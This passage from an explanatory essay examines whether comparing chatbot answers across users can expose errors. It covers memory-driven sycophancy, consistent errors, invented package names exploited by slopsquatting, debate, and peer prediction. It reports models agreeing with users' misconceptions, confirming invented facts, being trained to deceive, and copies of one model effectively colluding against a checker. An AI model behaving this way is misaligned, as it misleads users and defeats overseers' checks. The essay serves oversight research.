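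Mehri and colleagues, who founded a company that sells such measurements, studied citations rather than claims, and two answers can cite different websites for the same fact. Their queries also did not test breaking news, where a correct answer can become wrong within hours. Two answers given at different times do not contradict each other if each was true when the user received it. Outsiders also cannot control the search step, because an AI search engine may turn one question into several searches without showing them to the user.

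### Language, location and identity

The language of a question can affect how reliable the answer is. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 models on 54 factual questions at middle and high school level and found that they did worse in other languages than in English. A model could therefore answer a question reliably in English but give an arbitrary answer in French. If an English-speaking user and a French-speaking user then get different answers, the difference comes partly from the language and partly from chance.

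Location often changes an answer for good reason, as with the time of sunrise or the legal drinking age. But a company can also be wrong about where a user is. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues) describes 2012 experiments on Google Search in which 9 of 22 rented computers in Virginia received results for the United Kingdom. The likely cause was an error in a database that matches internet addresses to places. A user in that position would not know that the results were for a different location.

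What a chatbot has learned about a user can affect its answer even when the question has a fixed answer. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin. It found that the models' poorer performance disproportionately affected vulnerable users.

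### Stored memory and agreement with the asker

Many chatbots store notes about a user and add them to later conversations. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when those notes contain a mistaken belief. For questions with known answers, they had language models write conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception. They then asked the model under test the original question, giving it either no history, the whole earlier conversation, or notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from that conversation. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the one the misconception implied.

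| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The first row presumably reflects chance, since the model had no misconception to agree with. The notes raised the rate above that level by only 1 to 2.5 percentage points on science and medicine, but by far more on moral questions. Although Bensal and colleagues chose questions on which people largely agree, moral judgements are not facts in the way that dates are.

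The notes did more harm than the full conversation because they tended to keep the user's claim and leave out the chatbot's correction. When the simulated user accepted the correction, the switching rate with Mem0 on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. When the user's belief was right, accurate notes could help, and 38% to 43% of the model's wrong answers on science and medicine became correct. Every simulated user had already discussed the same question with the chatbot, so these figures don't show how often memory changes answers in ordinary use.

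Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, found much larger effects on factual questions, though under conditions that encouraged them. They gave three small open models material from users' past chats, then asked questions that resembled those chats but could not be answered from them. Accuracy was between 9% and 40%, depending on the model and how it received the history. They then used a detector to identify when the history was distorting an answer, and cancelled the history's effect inside the model. Accuracy rose to between 75% and 86% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and delivery method, so the models could evidently answer most of the questions.

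Random sampling did not cause these errors, because the software always chose the most probable token. But the prompts included an instruction to answer from the chat history, and some of the errors may have come from following it. A commercial chatbot that uses its notes as background would probably make fewer errors.

The wording of a question can also lead the model to agree with a user, even without stored memory. Cicek and colleagues found that ChatGPT was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that research had not supported, because it tended to call any statement it received true. It might therefore tell two users who submitted opposite statements that they were both right. However, the study did not test opposite statements. Its figures also imply that research had supported at least three quarters of the hypotheses, so "true" was a good guess even for a model with no tendency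 to agree with users.

### Splitting disagreement into chance and context

Entropy gives an exact way to separate these causes. Let A be the meaning of the answer that a randomly chosen user receives. Let C be that user's context, which is everything that can affect the answer except the random draw and rounding. It includes the wording, the language, the stored notes, the model version and the search results. Then

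H(A) = H(A|C) + I(A;C)

H(A) is the semantic entropy of the pooled answers. H(A|C) is the average entropy when the context is held fixed, so it measures how much the answers would vary if each user asked again in the same context. I(A;C), the mutual information, measures how much knowing the context helps predict the answer.

Suppose many users ask when a bridge opened, and half are told the 1920s and half the 1930s. The entropy of the answers is one bit. This could happen because the model picks one of the two decades at random for each user, with equal probability. It could also happen because half the users ask "It opened in the 1920s, didn't it?", the other half suggest the 1930s, and the model always gives the decade the user suggested. The table adds an intermediate case in which the model gives the suggested decade 90% of the time.

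| | Coin flip | Always agrees | Agrees 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| H(A), total | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| H(A\|C), chance | 1 bit | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| I(A;C), context | 0 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Two random users get different answers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One user asks twice and gets different answers | 50% | 0% | 18% |

With only one answer from each user and no record of how they asked, the three cases look identical, however many users there are. A second answer in the same context distinguishes them. Mehri and colleagues prove a similar result for cited websites. If researchers run a query once per occasion, they cannot tell whether a website is missing by chance or because the engine's set of sources has changed, no matter how many occasions they include. Running the query twice per occasion solves this, provided the repeats are independent. If the engine returns a stored copy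 of its first answer, it will look more consistent than it is.

The result also depends on which parts of the context someone records. Suppose an operator knows each user's language, L, but not the stored notes, M. The apparent amount of chance is then

H(A|L) = H(A|L,M) + I(A;M|L)

The last term is the effect of the notes, which the operator would mistake for chance. A model will therefore seem to guess more than it does when the operator pools answers with little information about their context.

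### Is agreeing with everyone confabulation?

The wrong answers about the bridge count as confabulations even if the model always agrees with the user, so that one group gets the same wrong answer every time, as it would with a consistent error. Confabulation covers answers that depend on any irrelevant detail, and a user's beliefs have no bearing on when a bridge opened, so an answer that depends on them is arbitrary. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory, applies a similar standard to memory-induced sycophancy. It counts an answer as a failure if stored beliefs sway it when it should be factual and independent of what the user believes.

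The differing answers are not necessarily guesses, though. A model that agrees with every user may still have learned the correct date. In Bensal and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 answered 94.8% of the moral questions correctly with no history and only 55.7% with notes from Mem0, so it could answer many of the questions it got wrong with the notes. But a model that knows nothing about the bridge might also accept any date the user suggests, so zero entropy within a context doesn't show that the model knows the answer.

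Asking the question neutrally several times can help show whether the model is guessing or giving way to users. If the dates vary, the model is probably guessing, and the users' suggestions were determining which guess they got. If the date stays the same, the model has a settled answer, possibly a wrong one, that it was abandoning to agree with users. A model that is guessing should say that it doesn't know, while one that is giving way should keep to its answer.

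### Paired controls

Researchers faced the same problem with web search before chatbots became common. Hannak and colleagues wanted to know how much Google personalised its results, but results for identical searches could also differ because of index updates, differences between data centres or A/B tests. They recruited 200 people in the United States, each of whom ran 80 searches through a computer the researchers controlled. Two new Google accounts with almost no history ran each search at the same time as the participant. The researchers sent every search to a single Google address so that differences between data centres could not affect the comparison.

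The two new accounts were controls with no relevant differences, so any disagreement between their results was noise. Participants' results differed from a control's more often than the controls' results differed from each other, by 11.7 percentage points on average. Hannak and colleagues attributed this excess to personalisation. It was greatest for queries about companies and politics. Factual and health queries such as "what is gout" were among the least personalised. This is encouraging for comparisons of factual answers, but search engines in 2012 did not have the kind of notes that chatbots now keep.

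To find out which features mattered, the researchers also created accounts that differed in only one respect, such as age or browser, and duplicated one account in each experiment. Only being logged in and the location of the internet address had a measurable effect. They waited 11 minutes between searches because an earlier search could influence the next one. Someone who had just searched for "hawaii", for instance, got Hawaiian results for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters. Likewise, each repeat of a question to a chatbot needs a new conversation, and the chatbot must not save the first answer to its memory.

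*Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (2018) used a browser extension to run each search simultaneously in a volunteer's normal window and in an incognito window, which does not use the volunteer's cookies. A similar test could compare a chatbot's answers in a normal chat and in a temporary chat that ignores stored notes, but it would need more than one answer from each to separate the effect of the notes from chance.

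Skipping the control can make noise look like an effect. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether reminding a small coding agent of its last finding helped it solve tasks. One comparison showed a gain of 6.3 percentage points, but the agent's score without reminders changed by just as much when the researchers reran it. On 50 new tasks, the agent solved 23 without reminders and 18 with them.

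For chatbots, even subtracting the noise between two controls can give the wrong result. Suppose the bridge question, asked neutrally from new accounts, produces each decade half the time, while real users always get the decade they suggest. A user's answer differs from a control's half the time, and so do the two controls' answers. The excess is zero, even though the users' suggestions completely determine what they hear. The solution is to repeat the user's own question as well. If D is the chance that two answers differ, the quantity

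2 × D(user, control) − D(user, user) − D(control, control)

is zero only if the user and the control have the same probability of getting each answer. Here it is 2 × 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which correctly reveals the effect of the suggestion.

Paired controls work best for averages over many users and questions, because a few repeats are weak evidence about any one case. Mehri and colleagues calculate that a website missing from three answers in a row could still have up to a 63% chance of appearing in each answer, at the 95% confidence level. The same calculation applies to a user who asks about the bridge three times and never gets the other decade.

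## Errors that every user receives

Asking a question several times can help separate guesswork from the effects of context, but it cannot reveal a wrong answer that every user receives. The argument's third premise is that the errors that matter cause answers to disagree. How far this holds depends on the share of a chatbot's errors that vary between conversations, and that share differs greatly between models and between kinds of question.

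### Counting consistent errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted consistent errors by first putting each question to a model at temperature zero and marking the answer against a reference. If the answer was wrong, they drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They classed the error as consistent only if all 16 answers had the same meaning.

Tan and colleagues ran the test on nine open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more, so consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. They leave the cause open, but suggest it could be common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training.

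Some of these errors might still vary among real users, because a temperature of 0.5 suppresses unlikely answers. In effect, it squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a single token decides between two answers, and the model would choose the wrong one 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, a common default. At 0.5, it would choose the wrong one 94% of the time. All 15 extra answers would then repeat the error about 40% of the time, compared with 3.5% at a temperature of 1.

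Tan and colleagues also tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One version of the test used only inconsistent errors as the wrong answers, and the other used only consistent errors. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
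| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal state | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was among the best detectors of inconsistent errors but the worst detector of consistent ones. Consistent errors have an entropy close to zero, while some correct answers vary, so the detector rates those correct answers as more suspect than the errors. Its score could therefore fall below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

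The trained classifiers did better, but ordinary users cannot run them because they require access to the model's internal workings and a supply of questions with known answers. When trained on one question set and tested on the other, the single-model classifier had an AUROC of only 0.69 to 0.79 on consistent errors.

### Errors that survive a change of wording

An error that persists when one prompt is repeated may still disappear when a user words the question differently, as happened with the prime number 3691. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) studied this in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, using 16 models and eight sets of questions with fixed answer options. They changed details that should not matter, such as the order of the options or of the worked examples before the question, and for some sets they also paraphrased the text. They call it prompt multiplicity when different prompts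 give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions.

One example is a medical question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B chose different drugs when the order of the options changed. The version trained to follow instructions chose tetracycline every time, which has known risks in pregnancy. Both models were wrong, but only the first would have given users contradictory answers.

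Equally accurate models can differ greatly in how often their answers change. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct were both right about 35% of the time, and changing the prompt barely affected either score. But Llama 2 changed its answer to 61% of the questions for at least one prompt, compared with only 31% for Llama 3. Comparing answers across users would therefore reveal much more about Llama 2.

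How much errors vary also depends on the subject. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a test designed around popular myths and misconceptions, were the same whatever the prompt, while errors on the medical questions varied far more. This seriously weakens the third premise, because a chatbot could repeat a common misconception to many people without any of them noticing a contradiction.

Ganesh and colleagues also tested whether four simple detectors, including one based on SelfCheckGPT, respond to the correctness or the stability of answers. For each model, they compared the average detector scores of right and wrong answers, then of stable and unstable ones. They used three question sets, which gave 12 combinations of detector and set. Scores for stable and unstable answers differed by a statistically significant amount in 11 combinations, and scores for right and wrong answers did in six. On TruthfulQA,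 no detector separated right answers from wrong ones.

They conclude that detectors track consistency rather than correctness. That is a little too strong, since half the tests found a link with correctness, and comparing averages can understate how well a detector works. The results fit the more modest claim that these detectors mainly find errors that vary from one answer to the next.

Giving a model sources to read can expose errors that comparing answers would otherwise miss. When Ganesh and colleagues added passages from Wikipedia, the models made fewer errors overall, but many errors that had been stable began to vary with the wording of the question, because paraphrases retrieved different passages. A chatbot that searches the web might therefore contradict itself on questions that it would otherwise get wrong every time.

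Differences in wording can also give cross-user comparison an advantage over replay. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that three small models answered correctly every time when asked directly, then found ordinary changes to the prompt that led the same models to answer wrongly with high certainty. Two users who asked in these different ways would get contradictory answers.

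### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies are small, old or both. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones with the help of 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. One question set was GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test with four options per question.

GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate overall. It reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

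Part of this consistency came from the format. When Ding reordered the options for 48 of the questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of them. A model may tend to choose certain letters, and this tendency would not affect a user who asks a question without lettered options. Ding also notes that some of the questions seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

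A smaller test on Anthropic's Claude models, with 48 questions asked ten times each, had similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of high-agreement answers were wrong. Newer models have since replaced these, but the results don't suggest that consistent errors were disappearing as models improved. The questions were chosen for their difficulty, so agreement is probably much better evidence of accuracy on everyday questions.

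*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found a related problem in medicine. Models that applied the same concept more consistently across related prompts were also more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after accounting for their performance on standard tests.

### Invented software packages

Code written by a chatbot may rely on packages, which are software that programmers can download from a public registry with one command. Models sometimes invent a package name. An attacker can then register that name and upload malware under it, a practice called slopsquatting. The most dangerous invented names are those that recur, because the attacker has to predict which names future users will receive.

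Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models from 2023 and 2024 mentioned packages that did not exist. On average, these made up 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models and 21.7% of those mentioned by open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist.

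Invented package names often recurred even though each model received each prompt only once. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned invented packages 1,098 times but used only 605 different names. All five models invented the same 104 names. These were fewer than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but accounted for 42% of all mentions of invented packages. More than half of the 104 differ by a single edit from the name of a real package. Churilov suggests that tutorials often use informal names for packages, and that models apply naming conventions too broadly.

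Comparing users' answers would be a poor way to catch invented package names. Two different packages may both be good choices, as with other recommendations, and users who receive the same invented name have no disagreement to notice. Looking up the name in the registry is quicker and usually shows whether it was invented. The lookup fails if someone has already registered the name, which happened to about 1% of the invented names within six months. At least one of those packages contained malware.

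### A thousand questions

Comparing answers across users can't expose an error that every user receives. Suppose five users each ask a chatbot the same 1,000 questions. It answers 880 correctly for every user, gives every user the same wrong answer to 40, and guesses on the other 80. A quarter of its guesses are right, and the wrong ones vary so much that the five users almost never all agree. Each user then receives about 100 wrong answers, and disagreement can expose only the 60 or so that were guesses.

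The consistent errors produce 40 × 5 = 200 wrong answers, and the guesses produce 80 × 5 × 0.75 = 300. Disagreement exposes nearly all of the 300 and none of the 200, or about 60% of the wrong answers. Suppose a better version of the chatbot guesses on only 20 of the 80 questions and answers the other 60 correctly, but still makes the same 40 consistent errors.

| | Guesses on 80 questions | Guesses on 20 questions |
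|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from consistent errors | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong answers from guesses | 300 | 75 |
| Share of all answers that are wrong | 10% | 5.5% |
| Share of wrong answers that disagreement exposes | 60% | 27% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 4.3% | 4.1% |

The better chatbot gives far fewer wrong answers, but disagreement exposes a much smaller share of them. Comparing answers therefore brings less benefit, because unanimous answers are only about as reliable as before. Agreement raised a user's confidence from 90% to nearly 96% with the earlier chatbot, and raises it from 94.5% to about 96% with the better one.

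Adding more users does not solve the problem. If each guess is equally likely to be any of four answers, comparing two users' answers would expose 45% of the wrong answers in the first case. Comparing five users' answers would expose 60%, and comparing a million would still expose only 60%. Fewer wrong answers are exposed if the chatbot makes one wrong guess more often than others. If all of its wrong guesses on a question were the same, five users would all receive that guess 24% of the time, and comparing their answers would expose only 41% of the wrong answers.

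Actual results vary about as widely as these two cases. The two-answer test by Kalai and colleagues exposed about two thirds of errors for most models, while the study of business hypotheses by Cicek and colleagues exposed about 30%. The kind of question probably explains part of the difference. A model that doesn't know a specific fact has many possible guesses, but a model asked whether a plausible statement is true has only two possible answers and may favour one of them.

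### Comparing different chatbots

Users could also compare answers from different companies' chatbots, as people on X can do with Grok and Perplexity. A second chatbot may not share the first one's consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. Adding evidence from a second model also improved their classifier (last row of their results).

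The second model can read the first model's answer instead of writing its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) proposes measuring how improbable each token of that answer is under the second model, which requires neither training nor known answers. Like a contradiction between two chatbots, a high score suggests that something is wrong, but the first model may have been repeating a consistent error rather than guessing.

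Other studies have found that different models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among three wrong options. In a separate collection of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

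Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also tended to make similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Chatbots with different names may be more closely related than users realise. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

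Forecasts seem to show even stronger correlation. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" outcome on 568 questions that had since been settled. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both models' errors therefore depend on the same outcome, which partly explains the high figure. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered close to 50% would both be about 0.5 too low whenever the outcome was yes and about 0.5 too high whenever it was no. Their errors would be almost perfectly correlated even if they shared no misconceptions.

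#### Why both findings can be true

Tan and colleagues' 9.6% and Kim and colleagues' 60% measure different things. Suppose model A makes 100 consistent errors, and model B answers 60 of those questions correctly. Of the 40 that B gets wrong, it gives A's wrong answer on 24, which is 60% by Kim and colleagues' measure. If B gives that answer consistently on ten of the 24, the overlap is 10% by Tan and colleagues' measure. Someone who compared one answer from each model would miss 24 of A's 100 errors, a share that neither measure gives.

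Question format also matters. Tan and colleagues compared the meaning of written answers, which can be wrong in many ways. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, one of which may be especially tempting, and models may also prefer certain letters. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that a preference for particular letters was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models after accounting for overall skill, though most of it came from one small model.

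However, letter preferences do not explain all the overlap. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models, accounting for how often each model chose each wrong letter. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with an expected 38%. For GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, the figure was 6 of 12, too few cases to rule out chance.

Models can share errors even when they have no answer options to choose from, as when they invent package names. In Churilov's test, both models in a pair invented, on average, 22% of the names that at least one of them invented. With so many possible names, coincidence alone could hardly produce that much overlap. Still, most names came from only one model in the pair, so a second model would often have suggested something else.

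Some of the correlation may reflect how hard the questions are. Two students who learned separately will still fail many of the same hard exam questions. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed Kim and colleagues' data, allowing for difficulty, and the excess correlation shrank sharply or even reversed. They caution that this isn't conclusive, because researchers infer difficulty from which questions the models get wrong, and a misconception that all the models share therefore looks the same as a hard question. The distinction matters less to someone trying to catch errors, since comparing two chatbots that give the same wrong answer won't reveal the error, whether the cause is shared training text or a tempting mistake.

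#### How much a second chatbot helps

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) treated each answer as right or wrong and compared the correlation of errors within and between models. The correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. If every model is right 90% of the time and one answer is wrong, a second answer from the same model has a 71% chance of also being wrong. For a model from a different family the chance is 52%, and with no correlation it would be 10%. Asking a different company's model is therefore a better check than asking the same model again, but its errors are far from independent.

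The benefit depends heavily on the subject. Liu gave the same problems to four models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. All four gave the same wrong answer on none of the 60 competition mathematics problems, 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on another set of mathematics problems, 77% on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro. The shared GPQA errors that Liu inspected came from conventions that every model applied, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use. Liu attributes the high rate on MMLU-Pro to its multiple-choice format, but GPQA is also multiple-choice and has fewer options, so the format cannot be the whole explanation.

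Differences between models can also improve forecasts, though the evidence is modest. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and used questions with known outcomes to learn how much weight to give each model. The weights tended to be larger for models whose errors were less like the others', and were almost unrelated to the models' individual accuracy. On 94 new questions, the weighted forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.241, which was lower than the 0.313 for a plain average but only slightly lower than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

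Finding an error is easier than choosing the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so all 15 could have shared an error on at most 1.6%. On every other question, a user who received a wrong answer could have found a model that contradicted it. But the comparison would also have cast doubt on many correct answers, because often at least one of the 15 models gets a question wrong.

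## What disagreement can show when nobody can check the answer

The studies of consistent errors all used questions with known answers, so the researchers could count the errors that comparison would miss. Comparing answers counts as scalable oversight only if the argument's fourth premise is true and the comparison still works without an answer key, as with forecasts, disputed points of law and technical problems that few people can solve.

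A contradiction still proves that at least one answer is false. Someone who knows nothing about bridges can see that a bridge did not open in both 1931 and 1934. This holds as long as the question has the same true answer for both users and the person comparing the answers understands them well enough to notice the conflict. The second condition can fail for technical answers, such as two long proofs that rest on incompatible assumptions only a mathematician would spot.

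Contradictions also set a minimum on the number of errors. When ten users asked about the bridge in the earlier example, the most common answer was 1931, which four of them got. Whichever year is right, at least six users got a wrong answer. In general, if the most common answer has share p, at least 1 − p of the answers are wrong. Averaging 1 − p over many questions gives a minimum error rate for the chatbot without anyone having to check the facts.

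Suppose the chatbot that guessed on 80 questions out of 1,000 was equally likely to give any of four answers to each. At most one of the four can be right, so comparing answers across many users would show an error rate of at least 6% (0.75 × 80 = 60 wrong answers per 1,000). The true rate was 10%, and the difference comes from the 40 consistent errors, which comparison can't detect. Comparison can't set a maximum error rate, because a unanimous answer may be wrong. It also can't show which of several answers is right.

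### Contradictions between different questions

Comparing answers can expose an error even when users asked different questions. If a chatbot tells one user that a bridge opened in 1931 and another that its construction began in 1933, at least one answer is false. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops this into a general method for testing models more capable than their examiners. The examiners choose related questions whose true answers must also be related in a known way. If the model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong.

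Chess programs are a good test because they play far better than any human, so nobody can reliably check how they rate a single position. But any player knows that rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling leaves each side's chances unchanged. Fluri and colleagues gave 200,000 such positions to the program Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 0.09% of cases, or about 180 positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.5. When the program examined eight times as many positions before giving each rating, such failures became only 3 to 6.6 times rarer.

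They also asked GPT-4 to estimate the probabilities of future events. The table shows how often its forecasts broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question first and answer both together.

| Rule | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with the opposite question |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 10.9% | 2.9% |
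| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Forecasts for two related events obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The special prompt largely fixed the problem it targeted, but it didn't make GPT-4 more consistent in other ways. Fluri and colleagues also asked the model each question four times and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the large violations. Comparing answers to identical questions would therefore have missed most of them. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the method works with any model.

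In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) use a model's own verdicts in place of an answer key. They had five models write true and false statements about well-known films and novels, then judge the same statements with the true/false labels removed. They then repeated each model's false statements to it in conversation as if they were true. A model that went along with a statement it had earlier judged false had contradicted itself. Claude was the most resistant, and Gemini and DeepSeek were the least.

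In a simpler test, Dutta and colleagues asked chatbots about a scene with a Hitler reference in each of 1,000 films. Within two prompts, GPT-5 confirmed that such a scene existed in 67.9% of the films, compared with 9.2% for Claude Opus 4. The researchers estimate that only 11.6% of the films mention Hitler, so GPT-5 must have invented most of the scenes it confirmed. An estimate for the whole collection was enough to reveal hundreds of errors, but not to identify the films involved.

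### Questioning isolated witnesses

Detectives question suspects separately so that none can adjust their story to fit what the others have said. Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, has an exact version of this idea. A checker with limited computing time questions one or more provers, who have unlimited computing power and may lie. With one prover, the checker can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

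In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that two provers who cannot communicate can convince the checker of any true claim in the class NEXP, which includes claims whose written proofs would be far too long for the checker to read. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger.

A second prover helps because a single one can adapt its answers to the questions it has already heard. In the two-prover version, the checker puts all its questions to the first prover, then picks one at random and puts it to the second. The second prover doesn't know what else the checker asked, so it can't adapt its answer to the other questions. Suppose there are 100 questions and the two provers would answer just one of them differently. The checker then has a 1% chance of noticing. If it repeats the process 1,000 times,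 the chance that it never notices falls to about 1 in 23,000.

Matching answers show only that the provers are following the same script, which they may have agreed on in advance. The checker must also test the script. It translates the claim into an equation and has the provers reduce it, step by step, to simpler equations. A prover who starts with a false equation will almost certainly have to keep stating false ones, until the last is simple enough for the checker to work out alone.

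Separate conversations with a chatbot provide the isolation but not this final test. Users who compare answers can discover that they differ, but if the answers agree, the theory gives users no reason to believe them.

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI applied the idea to debate, a proposal for scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. Experiments with human debaters showed that a dishonest debater could exploit ambiguous words. For example, there are four prime numbers up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). A debater who wants to prove that there are five can say that three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. Each statement is defensible if "between" includes 5, but adding the two counts includes 5 twice.

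The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent may question a separate copy of the debater that has no access to the later argument. The opponent can ask the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the answer is no, the second count is wrong. If the answer is yes, the opponent can attack the addition. The opponent can also show the judge any contradiction between the copy and the debater. In an idealised model, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP.

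Debate has two advantages over comparing users' answers. The opponent knows which question will expose the weak point, whereas users ask whatever they want to know. The argument also narrows to a claim small enough for the judge to check. The researchers still worried that a dishonest debater could win with an argument so long that neither side could find the mistake in it.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict others

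A method called peer prediction gives people a reason to be honest when nobody can check what they report. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert although it may be much weaker, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is

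log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer)

If the expert's estimate rises from 20% to 50%, the score is log₂(0.5/0.2), or about 1.3 bits. An uninformative answer leaves the estimate at 20% and scores zero. Informed, honest answers should help to predict one another because they all reflect the same facts.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers that scored well under peer prediction. The expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters grade the answers directly. In other tests, direct grading was worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger than the grader, but peer prediction still worked when they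 were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

In the theory behind the method, no participant gains by lying if all the others are honest and everyone starts with the same expectations. Qiu and colleagues point out that the theory does not cover participants who collude. Copies of one model can produce the same effect as collusion without coordinating. If two copies repeat the same false belief, reading one answer may raise the probability the expert assigns to the other from 20% to 50%, just as if both were true.

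Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no scheme based only on participants' reports can guarantee that honesty earns the highest reward. In their example, students grade one another's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but anyone can see how long it is. If all the students grade by length, their grades will agree and they will earn their rewards without reading anything. For chatbots, the equivalent of essay length is an obvious guess, such as "Smith" for an unknown surname.

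### How much evidence the copies add

The more closely errors are related, the less each extra answer adds. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models that acted as judges. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.21, and the researchers calculated that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for the effective number of independent judges gives the same result:

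n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

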